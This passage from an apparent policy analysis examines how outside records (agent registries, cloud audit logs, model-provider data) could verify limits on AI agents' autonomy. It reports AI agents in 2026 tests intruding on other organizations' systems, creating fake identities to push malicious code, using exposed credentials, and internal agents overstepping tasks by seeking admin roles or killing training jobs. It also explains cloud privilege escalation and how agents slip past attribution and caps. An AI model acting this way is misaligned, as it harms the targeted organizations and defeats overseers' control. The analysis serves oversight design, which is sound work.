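Authorizations are harder to divide. Suppose Calder's agent has spent $6,000 of its $10,000 monthly limit by March 20, when an employee starts a second copy to deal with a backlog. If both copies inherit the remaining $4,000, they can bring the month's total to $14,000. In general, if an agent has spent *s* of a limit *L* and *n* copies, including the original, each inherit the remainder, total spending can reach *s* + *n*(*L* − *s*). Spending therefore has to be counted for Calder as a whole and not separately for each identifier, as part 2 of its cap requires.

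Part 1 is less robust. It limits "the agent" to paying any one payee $1,000 a day, and Calder could argue that two copies are two agents, each with its own $1,000 limit. Part 4 doesn't prevent this, because it stops the agent, but not an employee, from creating other agents. Calder should define "the agent" as all the software that buys on its behalf.

When agents merge, a cautious rule would be to add up what they have already spent and apply the lowest of their limits. That works within one company, but if Calder and a delivery firm merged their agents, the new agent would have two principals, and somebody would have to decide which of them is responsible for a purchase.

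Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years", but a single query to a registry on another continent can take longer than 20 milliseconds. If Calder's agent created a helper for each of its 40,000 data lookups, the helpers would finish before they could register. The parent agent could collect identifiers in advance, or issue them itself and report them later. Either way, the registry would depend on the parent to report truthfully which helper did what.

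### False registrations and missing identifiers

An identifier is only as reliable as the registry's check before issuing it. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an agent created several fake online identities to win approval for malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A registry that accepts any working account as proof of identity would probably have registered all of those identities. A registry that checks company records would be harder to fool, but it could still lead an investigator to a shell company with no staff or money.

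A company could also lend its identifier to someone else's agent. Chan and colleagues expect owners to hesitate, since the borrower could ruin the identifier's reputation. They also warn that an attacker could impersonate another person's agent and that the innocent owner might be unable to prove the impersonation, so they think investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

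Agents that show no identifier are the largest gap in tracing. Chan and colleagues suggest that services test whether a visitor is human and ask for an identifier only from those that fail, but they expect AI systems to get better at passing such tests. People who run agents on their own computers may have no deployer to issue identifiers, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that issues them, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. Until such services are common, a missing identifier is not evidence that a person placed an order, and a registry gives only a minimum count of the agents a company runs.

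### Competing Internet drafts

Several engineers have proposed technical standards for agent identifiers. Two proposals from 2026 show how much the designs still differ. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless updated or replaced.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes a standard in which every request carries one identifier for the agent and another for its owner, and anyone can look up the owner's legal identity. Each record of an action also contains a hash of the agent's previous record, so a checker can detect a missing one. The records include the decision that authorized the action, which a bank entry lacks. Systems that follow the standard must refuse agents whose identifiers they can't look up. The drawback is that every supplier and data seller would learn who owns the agent.

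*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) instead ties each identity to a security chip, so someone who wants a thousand false identities has to buy a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware can still register, at a lower level of trust. Competing registrars would issue identities under a common governing body, much as companies sell internet domain names. But the design doesn't require a human operator, so someone who looked up an agent might get reliable evidence that it was the same agent as last month without finding a company to hold responsible.

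Hood and Drake also disagree about long-lived agents. If Calder sold its agent to another distributor, Hood would require a new identifier, while Drake makes identities permanent. A new identifier is better for a cap because the buyer shouldn't inherit Calder's limits or its March total.

Both drafts are individual submissions with no formal standing as standards. Drake's was set to expire on November 24, 2026, and Hood's on December 3, so either may since have lapsed or been replaced by a newer version. Suppliers have little reason to build for either yet.

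### How long attribution took in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside organizations' systems during tests. The attempts to work out whose agents they were are unusually well documented.

Hugging Face itself detected the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described how the company had reconstructed the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police but still didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified itself as the source, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

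According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. An internal security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and on July 20 it connected them to the breach. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI, describes how the company made the connection. On July 16, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the breach.

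The two companies made the match because the same credentials appeared in both sets of records. Agent identifiers are meant to make such matches possible, but here it happened by luck, nine days after the intrusion. Earlier activity took far longer to surface. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents on the site back to May.

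Anthropic discovered its cases only by looking for them. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began to review 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organizations the company had reached had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed even though the company had every transcript.

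The AI Security Institute's agents acted between July 25 and 28. The institute's own monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute told GitHub, where the agents had been active, before it published its report. An outside software maintainer had already refused the malicious code, but recognizing bad code doesn't reveal whose agent wrote it. Google took longer to speak publicly. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported in September that Google had confirmed May intrusions into three companies' systems during tests by an outside firm.

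In the cases of OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, the organization running the agents identified them from its own records. Outsiders found only malicious activity, or nothing. Hadfield and colleagues take the Hugging Face breach as a reason to introduce identifiers, since another owner might never have come forward. But agents that have escaped from a test have no reason to present an identifier. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services, so anyone who read those services' logs would have suspected the wrong people.

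Identifiers would therefore do little to expose agents like these unless services refused visitors without one, and even then an agent using a borrowed account might get through. They are more useful for a company like Calder, whose agent identifies itself because suppliers prefer to deal with agents that do. Chan and colleagues also claim only a modest benefit in their example of an agent that makes scam calls. They write that the police could probably trace the caller through internet providers, and that identifiers would mainly save time.

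### Surveillance and central control

The main objection to universal identifiers is that they would let someone watch everybody's agents and, through them, the people the agents work for. Chan and colleagues compare a long-lasting identifier to the cookies that track people across websites. Advertisers or political campaigns could single out particular agents and try to influence them, and services could rank users and unfairly turn some away. Governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an agent. Hadfield and colleagues accept that central registries make such exposure worse, and add that ordinary people might have to keep proving they are not AI.

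The proposed system combines pseudonyms with escrow, so that shops can't pool their records to follow a customer and only a legal process can reveal who the customer is. Industry can start adopting it voluntarily, without a new government body.

This protects people well against tracking by shops and advertisers, at least for digital purchases. A pseudonym does less for Calder, because the glove supplier needs a delivery address. The scheme protects people less well against governments, because an escrow is only as safe as the courts that can open it. Where courts do whatever the government asks, the registry would give the government a convenient list of everyone's agents. Using many registries would spread that power, but a company could then register one agent in each, and a checker would have to search them all.

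Much of this conflict is avoidable for autonomy caps. The caps apply to organizations, so a government could require identifiers for companies' agents and leave people's personal agents alone. It could also run routine checks without opening the escrow. Calder could give an auditor a list of its agents' identifiers, and the registry could confirm that the list is complete without revealing anything else. If the list had 14 entries and the registry had issued 15 to Calder, the auditor would ask about the missing one.

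## Reading an agent's authority from cloud accounts

Calder's purchasing agent runs on a server that Calder rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Calder's bank records show AWS only as a monthly charge. AWS holds evidence on two parts of the cap that payment and login records barely cover: part 3, which bars the agent from opening cloud accounts, and part 4, which bars it from creating other agents.

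### Servers, storage and the right to grant permissions

A cloud account combines a customer's contract with a cloud company, the bill and the resources the customer rents. An agent with access to the account can send requests to the company's management system to start servers, store files, run databases and use AI models that the company hosts. Starting a server takes one request and about a minute, and the company bills the customer for it.

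Some requests create a login, give a program a new permission or open another account under the same customer, rather than renting anything. These powers matter more than any single purchase because the power to grant permissions has no obvious limit. If Calder's agent rents a $900 server, Calder loses at most $900. But if the agent can create roles (named sets of permissions that a person or program can take on), it can create one with full control of the account and use it to bypass the limits Calder set on its original role.

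An agent can also gain administrator access through permissions that don't look alarming in a list. AWS lets customers attach a role to a server, so that programs on that server can use the role's permissions. An agent that may start servers and attach any existing role to them can start one with the administrator's role and continue its work there.

A checker therefore has to start with the permissions in the agent's own role, *P*₀, and add those of every role that someone holding *P*₀ could take on, attach to a server, create or rewrite. The checker then repeats this step with the larger set until it stops growing. The final set is the upper bound on the agent's authority in that account, so the checker should compare the cap with it, not with *P*₀. If *P*₀ includes an unrestricted right to create roles, the set covers the whole account after one step.

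Other settings can make the real figure smaller. On AWS, a permissions boundary limits what a role can do, whatever its own policy lists, and an organization-wide policy can forbid an action in all of a customer's accounts. A request succeeds only if every layer allows it, so a checker who reads the role alone may overestimate the agent's authority. Calder could let the agent create roles on condition that each new one carries the same boundary. This is much like Racioppi's rule that a delegation may only keep or narrow the parent's authority, and it has the same weakness, because it limits each new role but not their total spending.

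### What the company records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what cloud companies collect, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. The companies know the customer's name, billing address, card details and the internet addresses it connects from, although a customer can fake much of this. They also know which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, which it can hardly fake because the bill depends on it. They measure power use and network traffic in their data centers. They design their systems so that they normally can't keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

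Three more records concern authority directly. The account's current roles and policies show what each person and program may do. Quotas limit how much the account can rent at once. An audit log lists the management requests that people and programs have made.

Quotas can put an upper limit on an agent's spending, which a permission list does not. Suppose AWS allows Calder 64 virtual processors at a time in one region, and each costs 5 cents an hour. Servers running through all 744 hours of March could cost at most 64 × $0.05 × 744 = $2,380.80, well below Calder's $10,000. But AWS sets these quotas separately for each region, so an agent that can rent in five such regions could spend $11,904. Storage and AI models cost extra. A customer can also ask for a higher quota, so the checker must find out whether the agent's role lets it make that request.

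The AWS audit log, CloudTrail, records who made each management request, when, from which internet address, and whether AWS allowed it. Refused requests are useful in the same way as rejected payments.

AWS keeps this history for 90 days, and customers can't delete it. Customers who want a longer record have to set up a copy in their own storage. A checker who arrives in July to examine March may have to rely on files that Calder controls. AWS can supply signed hashes that reveal any later change to those files, but only if Calder turned that option on. Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative changes for 400 days, and customers can't switch it off. Whether the checker can find out if the agent created a role in March may therefore depend on which cloud provider Calder uses.

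### What happens inside a rented machine

The log shows that Calder's server started on March 2 and ran all month. It doesn't record the orders the agent prepared there, and it wouldn't show whether someone had started a second copy of the agent on the same machine. By default, AWS doesn't log reads of stored files either.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably tell large-scale AI training from large-scale use of a trained model, because the two differ in the number of AI chips, the traffic between those chips and the running time. This is promising for oversight of the biggest developers, but it helps little in Calder's case. The model behind Calder's agent probably runs at an AI company. The rented server only passes text back and forth and calls tools, so it needs no AI chips and looks like any small web program. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell access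 to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

Some customers choose to keep the cloud provider from reading their data. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes confidential virtual machines, which run entirely inside a protected area of the hardware so that even the provider can't read their contents. Major clouds already sell them. The same hardware can produce signed evidence of the machine's configuration. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, customers could use such tools to prove facts about their work without disclosing the rest. Calder might then prove that its server runs a version of the purchasing software that includes the approval step. That would be better evidence than a copy of the code, which may differ from what is running.

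### Separate identities for agents

In most cloud accounts, an agent has the same kind of role as a backup script. Agents are hard to pick out because there are so many software accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity.

The big cloud providers now offer identities meant for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, with its sponsors and owners, also covers agents in Microsoft's cloud. AWS's service for running agents, AgentCore, can give each agent its own identity and store the tokens it needs for outside services. Google Cloud can give an agent on its hosting service an identity in the SPIFFE format, and the customer can grant permissions directly to that identity. If Calder used one of these, the log would show the purchasing agent instead of a shared role, and a list of agent identities would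 be a first step toward counting Calder's agents.

It would only be a start, because customers choose whether to use these services. Calder can run an agent on an ordinary server with an ordinary role, as it does now, and AWS has no reason to object. An agent identity is therefore good evidence that an agent exists, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that there is no agent.

### Testing "no cloud accounts" and "no other agents"

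Suppose Calder gives an auditor read-only access to its AWS account. The auditor first works out which permissions the agent can reach, then searches the log for requests that would exceed the cap.

| Possible breach | Permission to look for | AWS log entry | What the log misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens another account in Calder's organization | Create accounts | `CreateAccount` | An account that the agent opens on the public sign-up page |
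| The agent sets up access for a second agent | Create users, roles or access keys | `CreateUser`, `CreateRole`, `CreateAccessKey` | A second agent that uses the first one's role |
| The agent starts a server for a second agent | Start servers | `RunInstances` | A second agent on the same server |
| The agent lends its credentials | None | Requests from an unfamiliar internet address | A borrower on the same server |

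If the agent can't use the first three permissions, the auditor can rule out those breaches for as long as the role has been that narrow. The log also records changes to roles, so if Calder removed a permission the day before the audit, the log would show the removal.

Finding an entry is less conclusive. A `RunInstances` entry shows that the agent's role started a server, but the auditor would have to ask Calder whether the server holds a second agent or something else, such as a database. If employees can use the same role, the auditor also needs to know whether the agent or an employee made the request. Creating an agent in AWS's own agent service leaves a more specific entry.

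The word "account" is too narrow for part 3. Google Cloud customers divide their resources and quotas among projects, and Microsoft's customers use subscriptions. An agent could create ten Google Cloud projects without opening anything Google calls an account. Calder should have written that the agent creates no new account, project or subscription with any cloud company.

The bigger gap is that an agent can open a new account through the sign-up page without leaving a record in Calder's existing log. The new account has its own roles, quotas and bill. AWS could look for other accounts with the same card or billing address, but Calder's auditor can't. The bank is a better source if the agent paid with a card the bank knows about.

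### A broad role the agent never used

The engineer who set up Calder's server attached a role with AdministratorAccess, a ready-made AWS policy that allows almost everything. The installation scripts needed it, and nobody removed it. The purchasing agent was installed later and inherited the role, because any program on the server can use it.

According to the March log, the role only copied order files into storage. AWS also lists when a role last used each service, and for nearly all of them it has no recorded use by this role.

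Calder has nevertheless broken part 6, under which it must give the agent no credential that would let the agent exceed the cap. The breach began when the agent moved onto that server, and an auditor can establish it from the role alone, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. Without part 6, the auditor would have found Calder in full compliance even though its agent could open accounts and create agents at any time.

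The role also affects how reliable the other evidence is. An agent with administrator rights can stop the long-term copy of the log or delete the stored files, so a clean record from Calder's own storage is weaker evidence that the agent created nothing. The 90-day history at AWS is as reliable as before. The agent may also have access beyond the cloud. If Calder keeps supplier passwords in the same account, the agent can probably read them, and the suppliers' records would not show that an agent had used the purchasing manager's login.

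None of this shows that Calder wanted the agent to have such powers. Forgotten permissions are common, and most likely nobody checked the agent's. Calder can give the agent a role that only lets it store files. Some clouds, including Google's, can also withhold a powerful role until a named person approves a request for it, grant it for a few hours, and log both the request and the approval. This is the closest equivalent in cloud permissions to a mandate that a manager signs for one purchase.

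### Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers

Calder's audit depends entirely on Calder opening its account to the auditor. Several proposals would have cloud companies collect or report information without the customer's consent, but they were meant to address other dangers, mainly hostile states and very large AI training runs.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks modeled on banking. Once a customer's computing use approached a set threshold, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning people who control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for, look into any company renting it out to others, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the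 threshold, and a customer who reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

The threshold would start around the computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. If Calder spent its agent's full $10,000 monthly allowance on servers, it would take about four centuries to spend that much. Egan and Heim set the threshold high because they want the burden to fall on a handful of developers, and they leave the large-scale use of trained models out of scope. An autonomy cap would need a much lower threshold and would have to cover the use of trained models, because an agent can do a good deal unsupervised on one cheap server.

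*Governing Through the Cloud* goes further and gives compute providers four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, and companies already do both. Companies cannot currently cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud company would face the same obstacle if it wanted to stop one of Calder's programs for exceeding its cap, unless that program had its own role.

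The US government came closest to acting in January 2024, when it proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule had no minimum size and would require cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it used to manage the account. They would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, so an American company like Calder would provide its details but the cloud company would not have to check them. Cloud companies would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

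The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called these identity checks costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the order behind them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures wouldn't work. The bureau itself reported that earlier commenters had objected that malicious actors are savvy enough to get around identity checks.

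The policy tracker AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. The identity checks rest on an earlier order, from 2021. The schemes of Egan and Heim and of Heim and colleagues are still research proposals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has meanwhile used export controls, which are legally binding. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote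 Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed in export law, or roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

The duty on data centers to look into their customers shows that a government can impose such checks. It adds nothing to what is known about agents, because it depends on where a customer is headquartered and how many chips the customer can use.

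### Knowing the customer and knowing the agent

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who is responsible for an account. Calder would pass one easily. The cloud company would know its directors, owners and tax number, but not whether a person or the purchasing agent had asked for the last server. The agent identities described above provide that information, but a company could have either a verified account or agent identities without the other.

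Customer checks matter more when an agent has no company behind it or pretends to have one. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a worm-like AI model that seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they write that providers should make sure whoever gets the computing power is a legitimate legal entity. Current sign-up procedures may not ensure that. Companies told the bureau that cloud providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method, both of which Calder's agent has.

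A check at sign-up could therefore help enforce part 3. If opening an account required a director's confirmation, the agent couldn't finish the process alone, and the cloud company would have a record of who confirmed it. The check would have to cover small accounts, which the high-threshold proposals exempt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats customer checks as one part of a "pause button" for AI, would also have providers tie usage logs to verified identities and refuse computing to unverified customers only above a threshold. Some companies now sell checks on the agent itself. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, whose "Know Your Agent" product extends customer verification to autonomous software.

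### Several providers, resellers and private servers

A cloud company sees only what its customers do on its own machines. If Calder's agent had a narrow role at AWS and an administrator's role at Google, an auditor with access only to AWS would conclude that the agent's authority was narrow. Proposals to limit computing face the same problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers use billing and usage records to report each customer's total computing twice a year. It concludes that providers would probably need a shared platform because customers could split their work among several companies.

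Banks faced this problem when they had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers split the money into smaller amounts, much as Calder's agent paid for one freezer in five parts. Congress eventually made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar and want cloud companies to exchange information, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without disclosing the rest. It would show that Calder has accounts with both AWS and Google, but someone would still have to read the roles in each.

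If Calder buys its cloud service through a reseller, the cloud company may have the reseller's name on the bill, and only the reseller may know about Calder. The 2024 proposal would have treated American resellers as providers. It would also have made American cloud companies require identity checks from foreign resellers, which the bureau noted might not track who their customers are. Without such a rule, an auditor has to ask for the reseller's records as well.

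When an organization owns its data centers, no cloud company has records of the computing done there. The most important case is AI developers' own research computing. Egan and Heim want large in-house computing to follow the same rules, but think the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Calder could avoid the cloud without a data center by running a second purchasing agent on a spare computer in its warehouse. Until that agent logged in somewhere or paid for something, the only outside company with any record of it might be the one that supplies its model.

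## What the records miss: human review and internal use

The company that supplies an agent's model sees more of the agent's work than a bank or a cloud company does, because the agent's software calls the model at every step. It is therefore probably the outside company best placed to tell whether people review what agents do. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to find this out from its own records.

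### What a model provider can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (a model's requests to use a tool, for example to run a command or send an email) from companies that build their own software on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. The second consists of sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company can follow from start to finish. Almost all of those sessions are software engineering.

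In the tool-call sample, 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

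Claude Code's default settings at the time made users approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users gradually stop checking each step and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. It accepts that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default to suit them.

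Anthropic also looked at 500,000 Claude Code sessions to see who stopped the work. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Some human involvement therefore happens only because the model asks for it. If a new version of the model asked less, a company's agents would become more autonomous without anyone changing a setting.

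Claude produced the estimates about tool calls by reading each call, along with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judging whether a person was involved. The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. But it sometimes found involvement where there was none, because a transcript can contain a human's words without a human steering the agent, as when the agent is moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound.

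The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement that shows up in the calls. A customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see them. If, for example, a tenth of the calls Claude counted as supervised were not, the share would fall to about 66%. If people also later reviewed a third of the calls it counted as unsupervised, the share would rise to about 75%. Nobody knows the real size of either correction, so the true share of actions that a person reviews could be above or below 73%.

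Anthropic also has no reliable way to group a customer's requests into sessions. If Calder's purchasing agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might see the five $1,000 payments for the freezer as five unrelated tool calls. It couldn't add them up, count Calder's agents or confirm that any money had moved. In its own sample, it couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through. And if Calder's software showed the purchasing manager each order that Claude proposed, Anthropic wouldn't see the manager's click.

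A payment company sees even less, because it receives neither the conversation nor the tool calls. At best, it gets a signature or a signal suggesting that a person was present.

Even a person who is clearly involved may not make the decision that a cap covers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If Calder's manager types "reorder beakers" and the agent picks the supplier, quantity and price, the manager is involved but hasn't approved the payment. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and where a limit on unattended work matters most.

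### Approval without scrutiny

An approval record shows only that somebody clicked "approve". Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval.

Anthropic therefore paid for a controlled test. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. In total, 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

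The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so an employee protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product, which gave it an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes didn't change. People may also review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though some may just prefer a different plan.

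If Calder lowered the threshold in its cap from $1,000 to $50, the cap would look stricter, but the manager would get many more requests and probably read fewer of them.

A checker can hardly tell a careful manager from a careless one by reading the approvals. Suppose Calder's agent proposes 30 large orders a month, and one in a hundred is bad. A manager who catches 90% of the bad orders has about a 76% chance of going a month without rejecting any, compared with about 96% for a manager as inattentive as the testers. An auditor could tell them apart much faster by planting ten bad orders, of which the careful manager would catch about nine and the careless one only one or two. Timestamps are a weaker clue. An approval two seconds after the request shows that nobody read the invoice, but a ten-minute delay may only mean that the manager was away.

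Careful reviewers and later auditors also need evidence to examine. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that approval becomes "performative" when an auditor can't follow an agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision. Han defines a "verifiability gap" as max(0, *R* − *V*), where *R* is the verification that the delegated authority requires and *V* is what the retained evidence can provide. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold, so an auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal.

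Neither *R* nor *V* has a natural unit, so the formula is more useful for stating the problem than for measuring it. It does suggest that if the manager approved a $3,000 centrifuge because the agent had listed three competing quotes, Calder should save the quotes with the approval, since a bank would have a record of only the payment.

Anthropic responded to the poor results by taking people out of most of these decisions. In its auto mode, an automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026 and is the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code.

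Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and a model graded them, but the gap is in the same direction as in the controlled test.

A company that adopts such a check may therefore prevent more harm while giving its agents more autonomy. Part 5 of Calder's cap requires approval from a named employee, so the automated check wouldn't count. Calder could breach the cap by switching to the check, even if the switch made it safer. A regulator that cares mainly about accidents might therefore prefer a different rule.

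In its February study, Anthropic opposed rules that make a person approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It favored asking whether people can monitor agents and intervene. This is reasonable for code that people can test and undo, but it suits payments much less well, because the money may be gone by the time a person steps in. It is also hard to check from outside, because being ready to intervene leaves no record at another company, whereas an approval can leave a signature there.

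### AI research on a developer's own machines

Calder's agent has to deal with outside companies because it buys things from them. An agent that does AI research may not have to. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use the most advanced AI systems inside their own companies first. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the sensitive jobs such systems do there, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

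Suppose an AI developer that owns its data center has 1,000 agents that write code, run small training experiments and compare the results. The developer caps the agents' authority by requiring a named researcher to approve each change they make before it enters the code for training the next model.

| Possible outside record | Calder's purchasing agent | The developer's research agents |
|---|---|---|
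| Payments | Bank, card network and credential providers | None, because the agents buy nothing |
| Logins | Hosted identity provider and suppliers | None, because the developer issues its own credentials |
| Agent identifiers | Registry, if suppliers ask for one | None, because the agents deal with no outsiders |
| Rented servers | Cloud company | None, because the developer owns the machines |
| Requests to the model | The AI company that supplies the model | None, because the developer made the model |

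The developer could exceed its cap many times a day without any outside company having a record of it, because its actions don't cross a checkpoint, the first of the five conditions for an outside check. Checkpoints work best for commerce, where every purchase involves a second party, and worst for AI research, where a large developer can own the computers, the code and the model. AI research is also the activity that could speed up AI progress most. A regulator that judged autonomy by outside records alone might worry more about Calder's glove orders than about the developer's 1,000 agents.

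The little that outsiders know about this activity suggests that it is changing fast. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Later, the share of Anthropic's research and development done with little supervision rose to 26%. Anthropic chose to publish these numbers, which bank or registry records would not have revealed.

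### Rented computing, code hosts and contractors

Few developers are as self-contained as the invented one. Several leading developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which log their management requests. But a developer that rents thousands of chips for a year can use its own software to share them among experiments. The cloud company's log might then show a large cluster starting in March and very little after that. Even the signals that can reveal large-scale training don't show whether a researcher or an agent started an experiment. Google is both a leading developer and a cloud company, so it can use its own cloud without an outside company logging its requests.

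Anthropic has described three actions by its internal agents that auto mode stopped, and they make a good test of what outsiders could see. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The third tried to shut down enough processes to end training jobs on hundreds of chips.

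The first action would have reached an outside company, and the second probably would have too. A cloud company might have seen the third as a customer tidying up its own machines. Because the check blocked all three before they ran, outsiders probably have no record of any of them. So an outsider's records could be equally empty for a developer whose internal checks work and for one that has no checks but whose agents never leave its systems.

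A hosted code service is the most promising exception. It can record who proposed a change, who approved it and when, which is close to what the developer's cap requires. Three things weaken it:

- An agent may be using the reviewer's account.
- A developer can host its code itself, and one that wants to avoid scrutiny probably will.
- The service keeps the records for its customer and normally has no duty or right to show them to a regulator.

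Contractors may notice things that logs don't record, such as whether anyone reads the agents' changes. But their contracts usually bind them to secrecy, and the law may not protect them if they speak up. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, while amending the bill.

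A small developer may also do its research with another company's coding agent, which gives that company a partial view like Anthropic's. The leading developers can use their own models without giving another company that view. Outside records capture more when agents leave the developer's systems. Hugging Face had a log of what OpenAI's agents did on its servers in July, but it would have had no record if they had spent the month rewriting OpenAI's training code.

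These exceptions help most with small developers that rent everything, and much less with routine research at the largest developers, where faster AI progress is most likely to begin.

### Model deployment cards

If outside companies don't hold the records, the developer has to provide them. The August 2026 workshop that designed agent identifiers also proposed a model deployment card, a regular report by an AI company on how its models behave in use. Existing model cards rely mainly on tests before release. Hadfield and colleagues suggest issuing the new cards after each financial quarter, with some information public and the rest available only to auditors or regulators.

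One part of the card would cover customers' use, including misuse and attempts to get around safeguards, and the other would cover use inside the company. The internal metrics could include the percentage of code that AI contributes, how long models can run on their own, how often agents try to escape or cheat on tasks, whether they collude, and how many employees can access the model's weights.

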